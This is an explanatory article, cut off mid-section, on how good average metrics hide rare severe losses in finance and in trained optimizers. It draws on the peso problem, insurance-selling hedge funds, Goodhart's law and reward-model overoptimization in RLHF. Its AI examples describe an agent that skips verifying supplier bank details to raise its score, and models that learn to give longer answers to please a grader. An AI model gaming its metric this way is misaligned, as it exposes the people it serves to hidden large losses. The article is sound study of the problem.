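# Latent tail risk behind good average metrics in deployed optimizers

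## What can a good average fail to show?

Latent tail risk is the danger of a rare, severe loss that has not yet shown up in any measurement of a system. It is most familiar from finance, where a bank or fund can report steady profits for years while building up positions that would ruin it under conditions it has not yet met. Machine learning has a similar problem because the people who train and deploy models also judge them largely by averages over past cases.

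Here, an *optimizer* is any system, human-run or automated, that chooses its actions or parameters to raise a score. Examples include trained models, lenders and trading funds. The score is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the owners want. It is often also an *average metric*, such as mean return, accuracy or task success rate, which pools results over many cases or a period of time.

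Suppose a lender wants borrowers to repay five-year loans in full. It cannot wait five years to learn whether its approval rule works, so it adjusts the rule to raise the share of borrowers who pay on time in the first year. Workers in a town with a busy oil field nearly always pay on time, so each adjustment approves more of them. The on-time share climbs to 98%, but the amount the lender would lose if the oil price fell and the field laid people off also grows. That amount is the lender's *exposure* to an oil slump. Exposure is the loss the lender would suffer if a stated condition changed, given the positions and dependencies it has built up. While the oil price holds, the exposure is *latent*, because none of the lender's metrics shows it.

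An AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings) can build up exposure to a rare, large loss while its average score stays high. Suppose a company has an agent pay its suppliers and scores it on the share of invoices it settles correctly within a day. Confirming bank details with the supplier is slow. Looking them up in a shared database is fast, and the database has always been right, so an agent that optimizes the score will drop the confirmation. Its success rate stays at 99%, so the company raises the invoice limit from $5,000 to $500,000. If the database were corrupted, the agent would now send very large payments to the wrong accounts, a risk that the success rate didn't reflect.

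In both cases something outside the optimizer has not changed, the oil price in one and the database in the other. A *regime* is a period or setting in which the relations a system relies on stay roughly stable, and a *regime shift* is a lasting change in those relations. *Tail risk* is broader and covers any rare outcome far worse than the typical one, whether it comes from a regime shift or from bad luck when nothing has changed.

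### Measuring the tail

Finance has two standard measures of tail risk. Write L for the loss over some period, counting a gain as a negative loss, and pick a confidence level α, say 95%. *Value at risk* is the smallest loss that outcomes stay at or below with probability at least α:

VaR(α) = min { ℓ : P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α }

*Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean loss within the worst 1 − α of outcomes. Formally, it averages the value at risk over every confidence level above α:

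ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

Here is an invented loan book with five possible years.

| Year | Loss | Probability | Probability of this loss or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | −6 | 60% | 60% |
| Ordinary | −2 | 30% | 90% |
| Poor | 5 | 6% | 96% |
| Bad | 20 | 3% | 99% |
| Severe | 80 | 1% | 100% |

The book gains 2.5 a year on average. The running total in the last column first reaches 95% at the poor year, so the 95% value at risk is 5. The worst 5% of outcomes consists of the severe year (1 percentage point), the bad year (3 points) and 1 point of the poor year, so the expected shortfall is (1×80 + 3×20 + 1×5)/5 = 29.

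If the severe year's loss is 200 instead of 80, value at risk stays at 5, while expected shortfall rises to 53 and the average gain falls from 2.5 to 1.3. Value at risk marks where the tail starts and does not depend on the size of the losses beyond that point, so an optimizer can increase those losses and still meet a value-at-risk limit. Expected shortfall accounts for the size of these losses, but it depends entirely on the part of the distribution with the least data.

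### Ten good years

Policy S earns 4 every year. Policy H earns 5 in a normal year and loses 60 in a break year, and each year has a 2% chance of being a break year, independently of the others. H's expected result is

0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−60) = 4.9 − 1.2 = 3.7

so S is better by 0.3 a year, and it has no bad years at all.

Someone who sees only the results will probably conclude that H is better. The chance that ten years pass without a break is 0.98^10, or about 82%, and in every such record H has the higher mean and wins each individual year. Adjusting for volatility does not help, because neither policy has shown any. Longer records help only slowly, since 67% of twenty-year records and 36% of fifty-year records still contain no break. A ten-year record without a break overstates H's true mean of 3.7 by 1.3 a year. The other 18% of ten-year records understate it by at least 5.2 a year,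 because a single break lowers the ten-year mean to −1.5.

Tail measures can miss the risk too. With the true probabilities, H's 95% value at risk is −5 (a gain), which is better than S's −4, because the 2% event lies entirely beyond the 5% cut-off. H's 95% expected shortfall is (2×60 − 3×5)/5 = 21, against −4 for S, which ranks them correctly. But that calculation depends on knowing about the 2% event. Calculated from ten years without the loss, H's expected shortfall is −5, again better than S's, because even a more careful formula can't account for a loss that isn't in the data.

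### How much a clean record proves

H beats S only if 5 − 65p is greater than 4, where p is the yearly chance of a break. That requires p to be below 1 in 65, or about 1.5%. How many years without a break would it take to establish that p is that low?

Medicine uses a quick approximation, the *rule of three*, to bound the risk of a failure that has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" If each trial fails with probability p, then n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the death rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation for samples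 above 30. At n = 10 it is rough, giving 30% where the exact bound is 26%. Even under the exact bound, ten clean years of H are compatible with a break every four years. Getting the bound down to 1 in 65 would take about 195 clean years.

A reviewer who put the upper bound straight into the decision would reject almost any risky policy with a short history, including good ones. H would be rejected because, with a 26% chance of a break, it would lose about 12 a year. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such conservatism can backfire when the number is used in further calculations. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the record with a prior (a distribution over p describing what one believed beforehand) based on all the available information. They also point out that priors meant to assume nothing can lead to conflicting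 recommendations.

Suppose Policy H has run for fifty years without a failure. A uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, gives an estimated break chance of 1/52, or 1.9%. H is then worth 3.75, and S is the better choice. The Jeffreys prior, another textbook default, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives about 1.0%. H is then worth 4.36 and is the better choice. Even after fifty years, the choice still depends on information outside the record, such as how H makes its money or what happened to other people who tried it.

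All of this assumes the trials are worth counting. The rule of three needs independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* for a business statistics textbook states. Go back to the oil town, and suppose 10,000 loans run for a year without one default. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.03%. But the 10,000 borrowers all lived under the same oil price. If q is the chance of a slump, a loan's overall chance of default is

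(1 − q) × p(boom) + q × p(slump)

and the record bounds only p(boom). With a 10% chance of a slump and a 30% default rate in one, the overall figure is about 3%, a hundred times the bound. On the question of how often slumps come, the lender has one observation, and more loans in the same year will not add a second.

*Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerdá, 2026), a Philadelphia Fed working paper on how banks forecast loan losses, uses data on US auto loans from a 5% random sample of everyone with a credit history. Most state unemployment rates in the data were between 3% and 7% from 2001 to 2007, but in 2009–11 they were mostly between 6% and 12%. A model fitted to the earlier period would have had an enormous number of loans but very little information about the labour market that came next.

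### Weak subgroups, rare draws and regime shifts

An average can hide a weak subgroup, a rare draw from a known distribution, or the possibility of a regime shift. These are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one does little for the others.

A weak subgroup is the easiest problem to deal with, because splitting the average by group reveals it in data already collected. If 95% of a lender's customers are salaried and default at 2%, while the other 5% are self-employed and default at 22%, the overall rate is only 3%. Splitting does reduce precision. The rule of three also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials, but the bound loosens as the group shrinks. If none of 3,000 patients has an adverse event, the upper limit on the event rate is 0.1%, but for the 150 of them who are over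 eighty, it is 2%.

Hendry and Mizon's *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* provides the most useful vocabulary for rare draws and shifts. It distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability. *Intrinsic* unpredictability is ordinary scatter, where the available information does not change the odds, so the best anyone can do is state them. A weak subgroup is different because better information would reveal it. *Instance* unpredictability is a non-negligible chance of an extreme draw of unknown timing and size, even though the distribution stays the same. *Extrinsic* unpredictability is an unanticipated change in the distribution itself.

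The Oxford Martin School illustrates the scheme with dice. Rolling three sixes in a row, which happens once in 216 tries, is an example of intrinsic unpredictability. Rolling ten in a row, which happens once in about 60 million, is an example of instance unpredictability. The unpredictability is extrinsic if a cheat has hidden a magnet that favours sixes on his own rolls and switches it off on yours, because the odds you worked out no longer describe the game. Policy H is a case of instance unpredictability, since its 2% never changes. The oil-town lender faces the extrinsic kind, at least if it has never considered a slump.

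In practice, an instance and a shift are hard to tell apart. Canals-Cerdá makes persistence the main difference, and a simple calculation supports this. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a draw ten or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100 for any distribution with finite variance. The chance of two such draws in succession, if they are independent, is at most 1 in 10,000. A run of extreme results therefore suggests that the mean has moved, although a single one may be bad luck. But an observer who waits for a run to confirm a shift will already have taken the losses.

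Whether an event was a tail event or a new regime can also depend on which variable is measured. A market crash is a single extreme draw in the series of daily price changes, but if prices do not bounce back, it is also a lasting shift in the series of price levels. Hendry and Mizon treat this dependence on the variable as a general fact about the two categories.

They also prove a result that helps explain why people trust averages so much. While the distribution stays the same, a forecaster who leaves out relevant information makes less accurate but unbiased forecasts, so the errors still cancel out. Once the distribution shifts, the same forecaster's errors can all fall in the same direction. Years of errors that cancel out are therefore weak evidence that a model includes the factors that matter, because it could have omitted them without biasing its forecasts until the shift.

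A shift does not always make outcomes worse. Canals-Cerdá counts both the Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic as arguably extrinsic. During the pandemic, US banks set aside far more money for bad loans, but actual write-offs fell to record lows.

### The peso problem

Economists use the term "peso problem" for data that omit a large loss because it hasn't happened yet. Mexico held the peso at a fixed dollar rate for twenty-two years. Peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits throughout the early 1970s to compensate savers for a possible devaluation. The data did not yet include a devaluation, so the extra interest looked like free money or a market error. In 1976 Mexico let the currency float, and it lost 46% of its value. A saver who had held pesos for the whole twenty-two years would have needed about 2.8% a year in extra interest to break even.

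The term *peso problem* now covers any case in which the frequencies in a sample differ substantially from the true probabilities and so distort what people infer (Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall, 2001, *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies*). Besides making bad bets look good, it can just as easily make good forecasts look bad. *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure* (Lewis, 1991) studies the years from 1979 to 1982, when the Federal Reserve let interest rates swing widely and the average one-month Eurodollar rate rose to 15.3%, from 7.6% in the mid-1970s. Traders suspected that politics would force the Fed back to its old policy. Suppose they expected a rate of 16% if the Fed held firm and 8% if it gave way, and thought there was a 10% chance it would give way. Their forecast would be 15.2%, which would be 0.8 points too low every month the Fed held firm,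 even though their reasoning was sound. The Fed did change course in late 1982, and Lewis found the pattern of returns consistent with this account.

One objection to the peso problem is that it can excuse any result, because one can always appeal to an event missing from the data. Bekaert and colleagues acknowledge that the problem exists only when there are too few data to estimate the distribution, so they added data from other countries. US short-term rates peaked at 16.3% in their sample, but Italy, Japan and Australia had all seen rates above 19%. Pooling seven countries required the strong assumption that rates in all seven came from one distribution. Allowing for the peso problem considerably weakened the evidence against the standard theory of long-term rates, but the theory was still rejected.

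In *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008) used a different check on the carry trade, in which an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates and lends in one with high rates. The trade has paid well on average, with a better return for its volatility than the US stock market. They compared it with a version that buys options to cap the loss. If the profits were compensation for bearing the risk of a huge unseen crash, insuring against the crash should have removed most of them. After adjusting for risk, it did not, so they concluded that losses in the unseen event must be moderate. They argue that the event matters because it comes when investors are desperate for cash and a dollar is worth far more to them than usual. They concede that some combination of loss and desperation could always be found to fit the returns,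 so they repeated the exercise with a stock-market strategy and got a similar figure for how much a dollar is worth to investors in the bad state.

That finding affects how large a premium Policy H should pay over S. If the owner values a dollar equally in all years, H would need to pay about 1.3 more than S in normal years to make up for a 2% chance of ending 64 worse off, but it pays only 1 more. If a dollar in a break year is worth three in a normal one, the fair premium is about 3.9. Currency traders know that they are collecting a premium and can argue about its size, but an optimizer that learns only from a record without breaks will choose H for any premium above zero.

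## How can a strategy earn a good record by accepting a rare large loss?

The most direct way is to sell insurance. An insurer collects a premium every year and pays out only when the insured event happens, so until then the premium looks like profit. Many trades that aren't called insurance have the same pattern of returns. A manager who searches past prices for trades that made steady money will find many of these, because they do make steady money in any period without the event. Savers then move their money to the managers with the best records, who make more of the same trades. All of this can happen without anyone lying or knowing that the fund is selling insurance.

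### Capital Decimation Partners

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, made up a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how good such a record can look. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), he applied the fund's single trading rule to real market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The table compares the fund with the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Investors use it to compare funds that take different amounts of risk.

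| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The rule was to sell put options on the S&P 500. A put pays its holder the amount by which the index ends below an agreed level, called the strike, so it insures against a fall. The fund sold puts that expired within three months and had a strike about 7% below the index's current level.

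In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360. It had $10 million in capital and collected about $1.06 million in premium. By mid-January the market price of those puts had dropped by three-quarters, and the fund had made 8.1% in a month. If the index had instead fallen 20% by the time the puts expired, the fund would have owed their holders about $11.6 million, more than its capital plus the premium.

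The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, when the index fell 8.9% and 5.7%. It then gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. The index declines were a mild test for a seller of crash insurance, but an investor could easily have taken the recovery as proof that the fund could get through a crisis.

Luck can produce a similar record. Lo calculated what happens when an investor picks the best performer from a group of funds with no skill, assuming that each fund's measured Sharpe ratio is a draw from a standard normal distribution. On average, the best of five such funds has a ratio of 1.16, and the best of thirty has a ratio of 2.04, slightly above that of Capital Decimation Partners. A lucky fund will probably do worse the next year, but a fund that sells insurance can keep beating its rivals until the insured event occurs.

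Some evidence suggests that some real funds have returns with this shape. In monthly data from 1996 to 1999, Lo found that an index of hedge funds investing in emerging-market shares rose by about 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500, but fell by about 1.49% for each 1% drop. An investor who looked only at rising markets would have thought these funds were nearly independent of US shares. The pattern doesn't show that anyone was selling puts on purpose.

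### How to imitate a skilled manager

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, showed that someone with no skill can copy the record of any skilled manager, with a probability that depends only on how good the record is. For example, a skilled manager might beat a benchmark, such as government bonds, by 10% every year. This example ignores the bonds' interest to keep the numbers simple.

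The imitator starts the year with $100 of investors' money and picks an event that traders think has a 1 in 11 chance of happening, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. The imitator sells 110 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. A fair price for each contract is 1/11 of a dollar, so the sales raise $10. The fund now holds $110, exactly enough to pay every claim.

With probability 10/11, the event does not happen, the contracts expire worthless and the fund grows by 10%. If the event does happen, the fund pays out everything it has. The fund's expected value at the end of the year is 10/11 × $110 = $100, so the bet adds nothing on average. If the fund repeats the bet each year for five years, its chance of an unbroken record of 10% annual outperformance is (10/11)^5, or about 62%.

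The general result has the same form. If x₁, x₂, … , x_T are the multiples by which a skilled manager beats the benchmark in each of T years, an imitator can produce the identical record with probability

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

Foster and Young tabulate it for a constant yearly outperformance:

| Outperformance per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
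| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A very good record over a long period is therefore hard to fake. But most claims of skill are for modest outperformance over a few years, and imitating that nearly always works. More frequent reports do not make imitation harder. An imitator who has to report daily can make a much smaller bet each day, and the chance of getting through five years at 10% a year is still 62%, even with more than 1,800 entries in the record.

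A clean record can be weak evidence of skill. If there are 1,000 managers, 50 might really be able to beat the benchmark by 10% a year, while 500 run some version of the insurance bet and 450 take no hidden risk and just match the benchmark. After five years, about 310 of the 500 have not yet had the large loss. An investor who shortlists everyone who beat the benchmark by 10% in all five years will exclude the 450 who matched it and keep about 360 managers, of whom only 50, or 14%, have any skill.

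Foster and Young distinguish a con artist, who knows he cannot beat the market, from an unskilled manager who believes he can. Given how funds pay their managers, both do best by exposing investors to a small chance of a large loss, so investors fare badly whatever the manager intends.

### Why no fee contract keeps the imitators out

Hedge funds commonly charge "two and twenty", meaning 2% of the money under management each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. Foster and Young invent a manager called Oz who runs a $100 million fund on these terms and sells contracts on an event that has a 10% chance of happening each year. Oz can expect to collect more than $19 million in fees over five years, and has a 59% chance of closing the fund without anyone finding out how it worked.

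Delaying the manager's pay still leaves a reward for faking returns. Suppose the manager gets nothing until year ten, and then 20% of the fund's total gain over the benchmark. If the benchmark doubles in that time, an imitator who fakes returns 3% a year above it still has a 74% chance of collecting 13.8% of the fund's original value, while personally risking almost nothing.

Making managers invest their own money does not separate skilled managers from imitators either. Managers can often offset their stake with private trades in derivatives. Even if a contract could forbid those trades, both the stake and the fees are worth less to the imitator than to the skilled manager by the same factor, so the imitator's relative position does not change.

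Penalties look more promising, because they make failure cost something. Let m be the total multiple by which the skilled manager beats the benchmark, F the fee for doing so and δ a deposit that the manager forfeits after a bad result, with F and δ measured per dollar in the fund. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and earned δ(m − 1) on it. Running the fund is worthwhile only if

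F > δ(m − 1)

An imitator collects F with probability 1/m and loses the deposit otherwise. The bet is worthwhile if F/m > δ(1 − 1/m), and multiplying both sides by m gives

F > δ(m − 1)

The two conditions are identical. With five years at 10%, m is 1.61, so with a 20-cent deposit, both managers need a fee of at least 12.2 cents. Any deposit large enough to keep out the imitator also keeps out the skilled manager, whose skill makes it expensive to tie up money.

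This proof assumes that the imitator cares only about the expected payoff. A cautious imitator might well avoid a contract with a large deposit, so penalties may work better in practice than the proof implies. The proof also assumes that the imitator can sell contracts at a fair price, with no trading costs.

In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no contract based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. They also conclude that postponing bonuses or taking back past pay (clawbacks) will not stop managers from gaming these contracts unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

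Even an investor who sees every position and trade may miss the risk. Lo built a second imaginary fund, which held no options. It traded 500 stocks in a way that reproduced the payoff of having sold puts on them, buying more of each as its price fell. For one stock that began at $40, the fund's holding rose from 5,850 to 33,013 shares in the week that the price dropped from $40.25 to $36.50. To someone reading a list of these trades, the manager would seem to be buying bargains.

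Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling*, are somewhat more optimistic. In their model, taking hidden tail risk is the best way for managers to look skilled, and impatient managers are more likely to do it. They propose long-term contracts that adjust payment dates based on the manager's cumulative performance. These contracts are meant to deter gambling, a more modest aim than screening out all unskilled managers.

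### Pay, competition and hidden tail risk

Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, argued that ordinary competition was pushing the whole financial system towards such bets. He presented the argument in August 2005 at the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, *The Greenspan Era*, and set it out at length in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005).

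Bankers in the 1950s and 1960s had little to gain from risk, because their salaries were largely fixed and bad loans could set off a run by depositors. By 2005 investment managers earned more when their returns were high and when their funds grew. Investors put a lot of new money into funds that beat the market but are slow to leave those that lag, so managers gain more from a good year than they lose from a bad one.

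Fund managers also have to beat one another. The surest way to do so without looking reckless is to take a risk that the comparison doesn't measure. Since funds report at regular intervals, the easiest risks to hide are those that nearly always pay well and very rarely cause large losses. Rajan's example was insurers and pension funds that sold guarantees against corporate defaults. They collected premiums in ordinary times and appeared to earn high returns for little risk.

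Some of these bets had already gone wrong. In 1994 several US money market funds, which savers considered as safe as cash, nearly lost part of their customers' deposits. They had used risky derivatives to raise returns, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly. Hedge funds that traded on small price differences between bonds never had an average monthly loss above 2.58% from 1990 to 1997, but they lost 6.45% in September 1998 and 6.09% in October.

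Managers who take the same hidden risk as their rivals get some protection, because they will all look equally bad if the loss occurs. Rajan worried that such herding also makes the loss more likely, since it pushes prices away from what the assets are worth. Mortgage lending before 2008 is the best-known case of people helping to cause the losses they were exposed to.

Rajan thought the least intrusive remedy was to have managers keep some of their own wealth at stake. This seems to conflict with Foster and Young, but Rajan was trying to solve a different problem. A stake gives a manager who already has the job a reason to be careful, but an investor can't use it to identify which manager to hire.

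### Scores that adjust for risk

Optimizing the Sharpe ratio leads to selling insurance, which means collecting regular premiums in exchange for accepting a rare large loss. The ratio is the usual way to adjust returns for risk, so an investor might turn to it if raw returns are easy to fake.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, derived the payoffs that make the ratio as high as possible for a manager with no skill. Let pᵢ be the true probability of market outcome i and qᵢ the market price of a contract that pays $1 in that outcome, ignoring interest. For a portfolio with average excess return a, the best return in outcome i is

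a + γ(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ), where γ = a / (Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ − 1)

People pay extra for protection against crashes, so q/p is high in a crash, and the formula puts the loss there. Here is an invented market with an average excess return of 2%.

| Outcome | Probability | Price of $1 | Best excess return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 45% | $0.36 | 3.8% |
| Normal | 50% | $0.49 | 2.2% |
| Crash | 5% | $0.15 | −16.3% |

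This portfolio's true Sharpe ratio is 0.47, the highest available in this market. In a record with no crash, but with booms and normal years in their usual proportions, the ratio is 3.6. The Sharpe ratio therefore favours this pattern of returns even when the record is complete, and favours it far more when the crash is missing.

The formula also caps the gains, because the Sharpe ratio counts unexpectedly good years as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always knew which companies would do best within their industry. A portfolio that combined their picks had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, although it could never lose money. A manager can raise the ratio by selling the chance of very good years, as well as by insuring others against very bad ones. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance Maximization of Actively Managed Funds*, found much the same for *alpha*, the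 return left after accounting for exposure to a benchmark. To maximize alpha, a manager holds the benchmark and sells options on it.

Goetzmann and colleagues describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. It told investors, including the Art Institute of Chicago, that it could make 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose money only if the relevant stocks fell by more than 30%. Its strategy appears to have included selling puts on US share indices. The museum lost nearly $43 million.

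Can a score be built that does not reward this? Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, worked out when one exists and what form it must take. It resembles the average of a power utility function, which is a standard way of giving large losses more weight than equally large gains. For yearly returns r and a risk-free rate f, the score is

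Θ = 1/(1 − ρ) × ln( average of [(1 + r)/(1 + f)]^(1 − ρ) )

where a higher ρ (above 1) puts more weight on losses. Take a fund that beats the risk-free rate by 10% in nine years and loses 60% relative to it in the tenth. Its average excess return is 3% and its Sharpe ratio is 0.14, so by both measures it looks slightly better than holding cash. With ρ set to 3, its Θ is about −16% a year.

"Manipulation-proof" here means only that a manager without special information cannot raise the score *in expectation* by departing from the benchmark. An individual record can still mislead. Without the tenth year, Θ is 9.5% a year, the same as for a manager with real skill.

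This also explains why such a measure can exist even though no fee contract works, a contrast that Foster and Young draw. A wiped-out fund has a Θ of minus infinity, which outweighs any number of good years in the average. A fee contract can't impose an unlimited penalty, because the most a manager can lose is the deposit.

### What a badly chosen limit does

A regulator or employer can leave the score unchanged and set a limit on tail risk instead. As the invented loan book showed, value at risk does not depend on the size of the losses beyond its cut-off. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) examines what an investor would do when obeying a value-at-risk limit in good faith.

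The investor in the model is averse to risk, knows all the probabilities and can buy protection against any market outcome. Suppose the investor starts with $100 and must finish with at least $90 in 99% of cases. Without this requirement, the portfolio would end up below $90 more than 1% of the time, so the investor has to buy some protection. Protection against the very worst markets costs the most because everybody wants it. The cheapest way to comply is to insure fully against the moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst 1% uninsured.

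Part of the money for that insurance comes out of what the investor would have had in the worst 1% of outcomes, so losses there are larger than they would be without the limit. The limit can also encourage gambling. When the market has fallen and the investor is close to missing the $90 target, the best plan may be to hold more shares than an unrestricted investor would, in the hope of getting back above it.

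Basak and Shapiro compare this with a limit on expected loss, which caps the present value of the shortfall below $90 over all outcomes. Every extra dollar lost below $90 counts toward this limit. The investor still insures less fully against the worst markets than against others, but ends up with more in them than an investor with no limit would, and never holds more shares than that investor.

In the calculated cases, a value-at-risk cap made losses in the worst markets 1% to 10% larger than having no cap, which is perverse but small. Losses under the cap were often two to ten times as large as under a limit on expected loss, though with some settings they were almost equal. So most of that gap comes from the expected-loss limit reducing losses, and the cap's main failing is that it doesn't protect against losses people probably thought it covered.

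An expected-loss limit also has a weakness because it assumes that the decision-maker suffers the loss. In Risk.net's *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management*, the mathematician Damiano Brigo points out that a trader who has already lost a job and a reputation has little reason to care how much more the bank loses. Limits based on expected shortfall can fail for such a trader in the same way as limits based on value at risk.

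### Bearing rare losses openly

A strategy with this pattern of returns can be honest and sound. Somebody has to bear rare losses, and those who do deserve to be paid for it. Lo makes this point about companies that reinsure other insurers against hurricanes and earthquakes. Their results in a quiet decade look much like those of Capital Decimation Partners, but they know how likely each type of catastrophe is and what it could cost them, and they set aside capital accordingly. Lo also accepts that selling puts on the S&P 500 may suit some investors.

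The contracts can be identical, so inspecting them won't always distinguish the two cases. One difference is whether the accounts treat expected claims as a cost. The fund that sells 110 contracts for $10 has expected claims of 110 × 1/11 = $10 a year. A manager who treated those claims as a cost would report zero outperformance, while the imitator reports 10% and charges a fee on it. A reinsurer charges more than the expected claims, and only the excess is payment for bearing risk.

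The other difference is whether the people who bear the loss agreed to it. Before fees, Oz's investors could expect to end the first year with about $104 million on average, roughly what Treasury bills would have returned, but with a 10% chance of losing nearly everything. Few would have accepted those terms if Oz had explained them. A pension fund might accept the terms of Capital Decimation Partners, since put options can sell for more than their expected cost. It would presumably want a smaller position, and it would not pay hedge-fund fees for something it could do itself.

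Honest sellers can still get the probabilities wrong, especially for events that have never happened. Disclosure is useful even then, because a fund can often state its exposure without knowing how likely the event is. In Lo's example, a fund's value at risk for the next week is $10 million. It may be more informative to give the figure as $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more, and $1 million otherwise.

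Reinsurers also rely on their claims not all arriving at once, but financial losses often arrive together. Lo models two funds whose returns are unrelated except for a shock that hits both at once, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 in any period. If the variance of the shock is ten times that of each fund's ordinary returns, the correlation between the funds over a long record is below 1%, so holding both would seem to spread the risk. In periods when the shock occurs, the correlation is about 91%.

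## Why does optimizing a proxy leave behaviour in new conditions unchecked?

Training compares candidate models only on the cases in the data, so how a candidate would behave in other conditions has no effect on which one is selected. The selected model may be the riskiest candidate in those conditions or the safest, and its score would be the same either way. A fund that sells insurance can likewise score well because its record does not yet include the insured event. The fund collects premiums for taking that risk, but a model can develop a similar risk without any gain in its score.

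### Selecting on a noisy score

Call the proxy M, the value its owner wants G and the error ξ, so that M = G + ξ. Suppose the oil-town lender tries out hundreds of approval rules and keeps the top scorer. That rule is probably better than most, but its score probably flatters it too, since coming first out of hundreds takes some luck as well as merit. If G and ξ follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero, variances a and b, and covariance c, a rule with score m has an expected true value of

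E[G | M = m] = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the same fraction for all rules that score above a very high threshold. With a = 4, b = 1 and no covariance (c = 0), 80% of a high score is real. If good rules also tend to have errors that raise their scores (c = 1), the share falls to 71%.

Selecting by score is still worthwhile here, because a higher score means a higher expected G. But the score becomes less useful for ranking the best rules, because the correlation between M and G among rules that score above m shrinks towards zero as m rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign".

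The formula assumes that each rule's error stays the same. But a rule that favours oil workers has a small error while the oil price is high and a very large one when the price collapses, and only the error while the price is high affects which rule the lender keeps.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. The examples below are theirs, except for the basketball team, which comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019).

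| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its error | A coach drafts basketball players on height alone |
| Extremal | High scores lie outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal | A wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer track damage |
| Causal | Acting on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal | A developer builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind |
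| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the proxy | Officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automated grader may learn to reward length. Training against that grader then produces longer answers that are no better.

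Only extremal Goodhart needs a change of regime to do harm, and the optimizer can cause that change by pushing into a range nobody has tried. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the proxy relies on a simplification that fits only the observed range, like a straight line drawn through a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the relation itself changes past a boundary, as the relation between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

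The other three forms can do harm even while outside conditions stay the same. Regressional error is present from the first selection, causal failures begin with the optimizer's own actions, and adversarial failures begin with other people's. An owner who checks true outcomes can, at least in principle, catch these early. Extremal failures stay latent until something crosses the boundary. In the oil town, either the lender or a fall in the oil price could do this.

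### Catastrophic Goodhart

How much harm a proxy's error does depends heavily on how often the error is extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of making language models more helpful. In RLHF, developers collect human ratings of answers, fit a *reward model* to predict the ratings, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward U is a proxy for an answer's true value V, and equals V plus an error X.

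Reward models are least reliable on unusual answers, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximizes

E[U] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the trained model's distribution over answers, π₀ is the base model's and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) × ln( π(x)/π₀(x) )

summed over all answers x. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely give.

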